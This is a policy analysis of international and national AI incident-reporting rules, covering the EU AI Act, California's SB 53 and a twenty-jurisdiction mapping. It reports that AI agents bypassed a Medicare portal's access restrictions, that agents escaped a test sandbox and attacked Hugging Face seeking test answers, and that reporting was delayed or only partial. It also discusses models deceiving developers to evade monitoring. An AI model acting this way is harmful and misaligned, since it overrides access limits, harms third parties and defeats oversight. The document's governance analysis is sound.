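# Binding international rules on AI safety and incident reporting: do they change practice when enforcement stays national?

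## What binding harmonisation is and where national discretion remains

Harmonisation means making the laws of several jurisdictions alike, either fully or only to a shared minimum. A number of states and scientists want binding international minimum standards for the safety measures companies take when they build and release powerful AI systems, and for the reporting of serious incidents. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report. National authorities would keep their enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide which breaches to investigate, prosecute and punish, and how severely.

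Rules can be binding internationally while enforcement stays national, and a good deal of international law already works this way. This arrangement leaves room for paper compliance, where a state adopts the required law and then does little or nothing with it. How much room depends partly on the type of instrument and partly on who makes the decisions between the signing of a text and a change in a company's behaviour.

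### Treaties, regulations, directives and voluntary standards

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. A treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. It creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. This is a serious limit for AI, because the host state of a leading developer (the jurisdiction where the company is based, and whose authorities can act on it most directly) may stay out of a treaty. Because the parties are states, a company normally becomes subject to a treaty obligation only once a national law repeats it.

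The European Union has stronger tools in regulations and directives. According to EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations*, a regulation applies directly in the member states once it is in force, without a national law to implement it, and people can invoke it in national courts. The EU AI Act is a regulation. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods, as EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* explains. Each state must write the directive into its own law, generally within two years, which is called transposition. If a state fails to do so, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can take it to the Court of Justice, and the state may be fined.

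Direct application removes the need to transpose EU rules into national law, but it does not provide inspectors to enforce them. Member states must ensure that EU policies take effect, but they "can usually decide themselves on the means of enforcement" (European Commission, *Towards an EU Criminal Policy*, 2011). Even a regulation, the EU's most binding form of general rule, can therefore leave most enforcement choices to member states.

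Voluntary standards are not legally binding, and neither are the EU's own recommendations, which the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law describes as "not binding at all". A company may follow such a text closely, but no authority can punish it for departing from the text unless a law or a contract makes compliance compulsory. Domestic law can bind companies without an international instrument behind it, as California's SB 53 does for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

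### Full and minimum harmonisation

Suppose an international text gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. Under minimum harmonisation, a state may require the report within three days but may not allow 30. Under full harmonisation, the state must set the deadline at exactly 15 days. According to EUR-Lex, the EU often chooses minimum harmonisation because some member states already have higher standards. Calls for a binding floor on AI safety also ask for minimum harmonisation. Both versions fix what companies must do, but not how many people will check that they do it.

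### Penalties, and the minimum maximum

A breach can lead to civil, administrative or criminal penalties. In a civil case, a private party typically sues, often for compensation. Regulators impose administrative sanctions. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department site, cites the Securities and Exchange Commission as an agency that works outside the criminal justice system. Criminal sanctions are severe and meant to punish. Öberg, in *The definition of criminal sanctions in the EU*, adds that public authorities start criminal cases and must meet a higher standard of proof. The choice of route therefore also determines whether the victim's, the regulator's or the prosecutor's discretion matters.

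When the EU harmonises criminal penalties, it mostly uses what is called a minimum maximum penalty. A typical clause makes an offence punishable by "a maximum of at least five years" in prison. This requires the legislature to set a maximum sentence of five years or more, but it does not require judges to impose any particular sentence. If national law also allows a fine for the offence, a judge may impose a fine instead of prison, and the state will still have met its obligation.

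Minimum maximum penalties are weak partly by design. The EU treaties let the Union set only "minimum rules" on criminal sanctions. The European Commission reads this as ruling out full harmonisation, so an EU text may specify only which sanctions must "at least" be available to judges. *Harmonisation of Penalties and Sentencing within the EU* (Asp, 2013) distinguishes the scale of penalties for an offence, the rules for using that scale, and the resulting sentence. Minimum maximum penalties affect only the scale. Asp grants that they are "not very important in practice" but sees some merit in the caution behind them, because every country ranks its offences against one another and any single figure set by the EU will upset that ranking somewhere.

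Satzger (2019), in *The Harmonisation of Criminal Sanctions in the European Union*, is more critical, drawing on a comparative study by 20 academics from 12 member states. The study found that in most countries the maximum influences individual sentences much less than the minimum does. National ceilings also range from twelve years in Finland to thirty in France and Italy, so the same number of years means something different in each system. The EU has nevertheless kept using this approach. Kert (2025), in *European Union requirements regarding criminal law and civil and administrative sanctions*, identifies it in the 2024 directive on environmental crime, which member states had to transpose by 21 May 2026.

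### The chain from text to practice

For a treaty, the process begins with signature, which is the government's decision and commits it to fairly little. If the treaty is subject to ratification, the state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature expresses willingness to continue with the treaty and obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. Between signature and ratification, the government has time to seek approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass whatever laws it will need.

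A treaty can take years to enter into force after it opens for signature. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) points out that earlier international texts on AI were soft law, whereas this one legally binds the states that ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and it was still not in force in September 2026.

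Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business press, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why ratification is slow. Governments get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty when they sign it, but ratifying it can require a parliamentary vote, negotiations between ministries and new domestic rules. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is hard law in form but has so far worked mostly as a signal.

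States can also shape an obligation when they accept it. Although the convention is binding, one of its articles lets each party choose how it will deal with private companies. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", a phrase broad enough to cover many approaches.

The next step is transposition, in which the legislature writes the definition of an incident, sets the range of penalties, names the responsible authority and votes its budget. In the EU, the Commission checks this work. Under the AI convention, a conference of the parties would follow how states carry it out, but Portfolio describes that body as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority.

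The remaining decisions concern single cases. Detection depends on the company, which usually knows first that something has gone wrong, and on inspectors, whose reach depends on funding. A regulator or prosecutor then decides whether to open a case. Under German law, for instance, prosecutors can discontinue proceedings over a less serious offence on grounds of expediency, as Satzger mentions in passing. A court or agency sets the sanction within the range national law allows. Finally, the company and others watching the case decide whether to change their behaviour. An international text can prescribe much of what the statute says, but it has much less control over these later decisions.

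### The arithmetic of deterrence

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the standard first approximation of expected punishment as the probability of punishment times its size. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is therefore an expected punishment of $100. A company that cares only about money will skip a duty whenever it gains more from skipping it than the expected punishment.

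If a company gains 10 million by skipping a safety duty, and faces a 5% chance of a 20 million fine, its expected penalty is 1 million. Tripling the fine to 60 million raises the expected penalty to only 3 million, so skipping the duty is still profitable. Keeping the fine at 20 million but raising the chance of sanction to 60% brings the expected penalty to 12 million, and the company does better to comply. At a 5% chance of sanction, the fine would have to exceed 200 million to have the same effect.

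The 5% chance of sanction depends on the later links in the chain. It would result if the authority detected half of all breaches, opened a case on 40% of those, and imposed a sanction in a quarter of those cases. If a binding duty to report worked perfectly, the authority would learn of every breach, but the chance of sanction would rise only to 10% and the expected penalty to 2 million, still far too low. Reaching 60% would take a rate of about 84% at each of the three links. These figures are invented, but in general a rule that improves one link does little while the others stay weak.

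Higher fines tempt legislators because raising them is cheap, while detecting violations is expensive. But as Stigler pointed out, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Similarly, if the penalty for reporting an incident late is as high as the penalty for concealing it, a company that has missed the deadline has little reason to come forward.

The calculation also assumes that companies know the odds of being punished and that fines get paid. But *How to Punish a Corporation*, a survey of behavioural findings, reports that corporate offenders do not know how certain or severe punishment is, and that US enforcement agencies have collected well under half of the fines they impose. At a collection rate of one half, the 12 million above falls to 6 million and skipping the duty is profitable again. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), in *What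 Works?*, pooled 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence. Of the strategies used alone (law, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy), only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of strategies deterred consistently. A new statute alone is therefore unlikely to deter companies.

### Two different duties to report

"Incident reporting" covers two duties that people often confuse: a company's duty to report to a national authority, as in the EU AI Act and SB 53, and a state's duty to notify other states.

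If AI agents run by a company in one country break into hospital computers in another, the company reports the incident to its home regulator. The country with the hospitals learns nothing from that report unless the home government passes the information on, and only a duty between states would oblige it to do so. That duty would in turn depend on company reporting, since a government cannot pass on what no company has told it. A treaty could require companies to report to their governments, governments to notify each other, or both, and anyone who proposes "binding incident reporting" should specify which.

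Companies and governments also have discretion over different decisions. A company has to judge whether an event meets the legal definition of a serious incident, and a regulator can penalise it for judging wrongly. A government deciding whether to notify its neighbours may weigh secrecy, embarrassment and the interests of a valuable domestic company, and outside the EU usually no one can fine it.

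### What counts as practice

Laws are the easiest thing to count. According to EUR-Lex, the EU publishes a yearly scoreboard of how many directives each member state has transposed, with a target of leaving no more than 1% untransposed. But a state could transpose every directive and never open a case. Practice therefore has to mean something that happens after transposition and that an outsider can measure: the number of reports filed, the time between an incident and its notification, the cases opened, the sanctions imposed, and the conduct of companies, such as whether they test a system before release or fix a known security hole.

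These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. A rise in reports may mean more accidents or more candour, and few sanctions may mean that companies obey or that nobody is checking. Stigler made this point about the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles. He complained that the agency had no criterion for telling whether this was the right amount of enforcement. One can partly check incident reporting by comparing the incidents that companies reported with those that came to light through journalists, victims or outside researchers, to see how many are missing from the companies' reports.

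## The AI safety and incident-reporting rules now in force

That comparison is only possible where a law requires companies to report, and few such laws apply to AI yet. The EU and California both impose reporting duties on frontier developers, but they define an incident differently, and the EU's strictest deadlines will not bind anyone until December 2027. Many other jurisdictions rely on guidance or have no reporting rule.

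### Two reporting duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the base for other products. A system is the finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop models or systems and put them on the market, have a separate reporting duty for each.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit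 is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the causes. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, but the rule does not require them to notify anyone else.

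Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities as appropriate. Article 55 sets no number of days. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

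A voluntary code of practice sets the missing deadlines for companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories report within two to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A memo from the law firm BCLP, *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways*, gives the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, as well as in their own logs. A company that has not signed must still report, but its deadline depends on how a regulator or court eventually interprets "undue delay".

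The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Developers therefore have to judge this themselves, and they have an incentive to decide in their own favour.

Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

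### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that companies need were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

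The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and it formally applies today. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the article that defines a high-risk system.

The Commission explained the consequence for member states in December 2025, in slides that the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. Until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk. Duties elsewhere in the Act for providers of high-risk systems may formally apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because no one is subject to them. The Commission was describing a proposal and used Article 86 as its example, but the same reasoning applies to Article 73 because both articles depend on the same classification and the adopted text postpones the same sections as the proposal.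 Article 73 therefore has no practical application before 2 December 2027.

Even then, the reporting duty will take effect slowly, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under the preamble, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could go on operating with no duty to report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

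Companies preparing for Article 73 also lack official guidance. The Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2025 but published only a draft for consultation that September. The final version had not appeared by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers of systemic-risk models, however, have had a reporting template since November 2025.

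The Omnibus left the rules on general-purpose models in force. These include the reporting and systemic-risk obligations for the largest models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most transparency rules also kept their dates, and new bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers still have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

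So the EU duty with fixed deadlines is dormant, while the duty in operation has no fixed deadline.

### What the AI Office gained

The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave its AI Office exclusive power over many of the systems built on them: those from the same company or corporate group as the model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including regulated products and systems that police forces or banks provide. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of systems under the AI Office will report serious incidents to it instead of to a national regulator. The office must then pass the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

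For these systems, the AI Office can demand information and order a company to explain a system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also enter and seal business premises, but only in the Union. A developer with its laboratories and staff in California can therefore face EU document requests and fines, but not a surprise inspection at its headquarters. Even inside the Union, the Office may need a national court to authorise an inspection and national police to help carry it out.

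When the Office finds a breach, it can order corrective measures and impose a fine. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. Companies that ignore its orders face periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The powers over models come from other parts of the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require documentation from a provider and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model.

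This arrangement departs from the usual EU pattern, in which the EU writes the rules and member states enforce them. Here the AI Office in Brussels has discretion over whether to act. A national regulator that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask it to step in. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will and, if not, explain why.

Staffing limits how much of this power regulators can use. In the December 2025 slides, the Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 more full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could redeploy internally. It estimated that leaving the same work with member states would take 117 staff in total. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their own authorities. Nearly a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified their contact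 points in full, with three more awaiting final national decisions.

The Office began using its powers over models within weeks of receiving them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By early September the Commission had also received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) includes the Commission's confirmation.

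Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine would.

The Office depends largely on insiders and business customers to learn of incidents that a company keeps to itself. Its anonymous whistleblower channel takes reports from engineers, contractors and others with a professional link to a provider. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so members of the public cannot use it to report that they suspect a developer of hiding an incident.

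### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident starts from harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set it beside the American definitions. In the EU, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
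- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, falls outside this list.

Three of the four events that count as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 require harm. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or modification, if it results in death or injury. Another is loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

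The remaining clause requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Usually only the developer will be able to tell whether the deception shows such an increase.

If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet been hurt, California's clause on weights does not cover the theft, even though the developer can never get the copy back. The EU's listed harms do not clearly cover it either, unless the theft counts as serious harm to property. If a model in ordinary use disables its own monitoring and lies to its developer about it, California may require a report before any harm occurs, but the EU definition alone would not.

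A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for failure to report, of up to $1 million per violation. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU ceiling is several hundred times higher.

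New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The two states now share a definition, though no federal law or treaty requires it.

The laws also cover different models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have to file reports in the EU but not in California.

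Gomez and colleagues compared the two regimes and found the same gaps in both, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Neither regime imposes a general duty to report near misses, combines related incidents that are each too small to report, or lets a company or regulator escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

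The EU's code of practice defines a near miss but lets the provider decide whether one matters. The AI Office learns of a near miss only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially undermined the case for the model's safety, and then usually through an update to a safety document. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers see safety problems first and also decide whether to tell anyone else.

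### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so have to govern models built elsewhere: the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They chose these jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read.

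Between June and the end of July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts rather than summaries or news reports, though they used AI models to help with much of the extraction. An outside expert then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When the team completed a search and found nothing, it recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish a country with no rule from one nobody had checked.

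The search produced 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Incident reporting was the emptiest of the four areas, with 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, against 78 confirmed absences. (The team tested each document separately, so one country can account for several absences.)

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on the EU's. The United Arab Emirates still has 32 provisions in the other areas, and Canada has a public body that evaluates models, though nobody is required to report incidents to it.

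Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty can be enforced only if it has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. The third, and the only one already in force, is a Brazilian resolution that gives public bodies 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI in the courts.

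Few of the duties fall on model developers. The study found nine provisions addressed to providers and classed three as binding and in force, all of them in EU law. Because of the Omnibus, only one of the three, Article 55, has practical effect today. The other six are guidance or clauses in a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years.

South Korea's 2025 framework law and its implementing decree place detailed, binding obligations on general-purpose AI providers above a computing threshold, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only South Korean reporting provision in the sample is in voluntary guidelines from financial regulators, which tell financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that has created, or may create, a risk to the wider system. The guidelines cover near misses, unlike the EU definition, but they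 apply only to the financial sector and carry no penalty. A draft notice under the framework law, out for consultation in mid-2026, may fill part of the gap.

According to the study, Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. Its reporting provisions concern government procurement and apply to public bodies and their suppliers. But companies there may comply more than these weak formal rules suggest. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and that much of their compliance comes from the risk of losing public contracts.

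Other countries handle AI incidents through reporting channels they built for other purposes. India's cybersecurity agency requires organisations to report AI-assisted attacks within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes raise suspicion. These channels already have staff and known procedures, but their original reporting triggers still apply. If a model causes serious damage without a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it.

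The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and everything on defence and national security. It also leaves out general laws that do not address risks particular to general-purpose AI. For instance, a hospital may have to report a faulty AI device under medical-device rules even in a country that the study records as having no reporting duty. The figures therefore measure how far governments have written reporting rules specifically for AI incidents, and somewhat understate how many AI failures are reportable.

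| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; national authority or AI Office |
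| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation; Attorney General |
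| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines | AI incident that creates or may create systemic risk | Immediately | Financial supervisor | None |
| Japan, procurement guideline | AI incident in government use | No fixed period | Another government body | None stated |
| India, 2026 intermediary rules | Online material involving an offence that another law already makes reportable | No fixed period | The appropriate authority | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
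| Brazil, judicial resolution | Adverse event involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Another public body | Corrective action |

### Whether failing to report is a crime

No rule in the table makes it a crime for a developer to fail to report. The EU imposes administrative penalties for this, and California imposes a civil one. Of the 27 provisions in the mapping, 19 state no consequence, and the rest lead at most to fines in the EU, corrective orders in Brazil or the loss of legal protection in India. Two Indian provisions deliberately separate reporting from punishment to encourage companies to speak more openly.

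The EU has left some room for criminal penalties. The AI Act requires member states to set their own penalties for infringements, and under the preamble to the Omnibus, these may be criminal when a company breaks one of the Act's outright bans. A member state could perhaps take the same approach to Article 73 once it has practical effect. Existing cybersecurity or product-safety laws could also make it an offence to conceal an incident involving AI, and the mapping might not include such offences.

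### The international layer

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the main attempt to bind states to common rules on AI. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to have measures for assessing and reducing risks. It does not define a serious incident, and it sets no deadline for a company to report one or for a government to warn another. Parties are to exchange information about significant effects of AI where appropriate, but each party decides when that is.

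The convention has wide exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption matters for frontier AI because developers may first encounter dangerous behaviour while testing a model internally.

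Supervision would rest largely on governments' reports to the conference of the parties about their own measures. The convention was not yet in force in September 2026. It also does not reflect the full range of countries that AI affects. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating the text, including five from Latin America but none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia.

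The G7's Hiroshima Process, launched in 2023 for developers of the most advanced AI systems, has a broader following, with sixteen of the twenty mapped jurisdictions among its "Friends". But its code of conduct is voluntary, and no authority can penalise a company for leaving it.

The AI Act is therefore the one instrument here that binds companies across national borders today, and it binds frontier developers through a regulator in Brussels. Once the high-risk rules apply, public authorities will also have to pass on what companies tell them to the Commission and the member states, but neither Article 73 nor the Omnibus provision on reports to the AI Office requires anyone to warn a government outside the Union.

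## How the AI incidents of 2026 were reported across borders

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The Australian government learned of the intrusion from an email in September. In July, hundreds of other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to report either intrusion, and California sued over the Hugging Face intrusion under older laws written for other purposes.

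### From the Medicare portal to the Prime Minister's office

The Medicare portal gives researchers aggregate figures on health spending. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and retrieved non-public files. This happened on 18 June US time, or 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor.

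OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. This was 84 days after the agent's first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

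OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, but the formal notice came only after that meeting.

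The email then sat in the inbox for about 36 hours until Services Australia's security staff made their daily check. They began verifying the report after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the report nine days after the email arrived. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could have managed the inbox better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

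OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by day 55 of the 84, and it sent the email 29 days later. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period, because the clock starts when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day limit and used all of it, Australia would have received the email on 27 August, two weeks earlier. Shortening the first period would take better monitoring of agents, which is a matter for safety rules. A designated contact point with staff on duty might have prevented the separate nine-day delay inside the government.

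### What the EU and American laws would have required

OpenAI took longer to report the event than any fixed deadline in the EU or Californian rules would have allowed. But those deadlines apply only to events that meet the rules' legal definitions of an incident, and this one probably met none of them.

| Rule | Latest reporting date, counting from 12 August | Who would have received the report | Would the rule have applied? |
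|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | Regulator of the EU member state where the incident occurred | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for signatories of the code of practice | 14 to 27 August, depending on severity | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Probably not |
| California, SB 53 | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Almost certainly not |

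Article 73 did not yet apply, and the incident took place outside the EU. Article 55 was in force, but the incident caused far less than the serious harm that the EU definition requires. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act covers only models on the EU market and that this agent was internal.

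California's one trigger that does not require harm concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got past someone else's restrictions.

Even if the event had met one of these definitions, the report would have gone to Brussels or to a California state office, and neither law obliges the recipient to warn Australia. OpenAI's email was late, but it was more than these laws required. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

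That discretion also affected how much Australia knew after the first notice. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers believed OpenAI's agents had used three other Australian websites normally and seen only public information. OpenAI then disclosed that agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system. It later added a fire-history service in New South Wales to the list, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. A duty to send one report would not have been enough here. The regular updates in the EU's code of practice would not have helped either, because they cover only incidents that meet its definition.

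### OpenAI's own reporting framework

On 16 September, six days after the email and before the Australian public had heard anything, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting model misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The six case reports it released with the framework did not include the Medicare intrusion.

According to Tom's Hardware, the framework's design would explain this. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The six published cases came from faster tracks. Announcing a weakness in someone's website before the owner has fixed it could help attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the owner. Under this arrangement, the public may wait longest to hear about the incidents that affected outsiders, and no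 authority can penalise OpenAI for taking too long.

A case in Germany gives more reason to doubt voluntary disclosure. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

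### Whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face attack began during a cybersecurity evaluation of experimental models, which escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. California alleges that about 700 agents then attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

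OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

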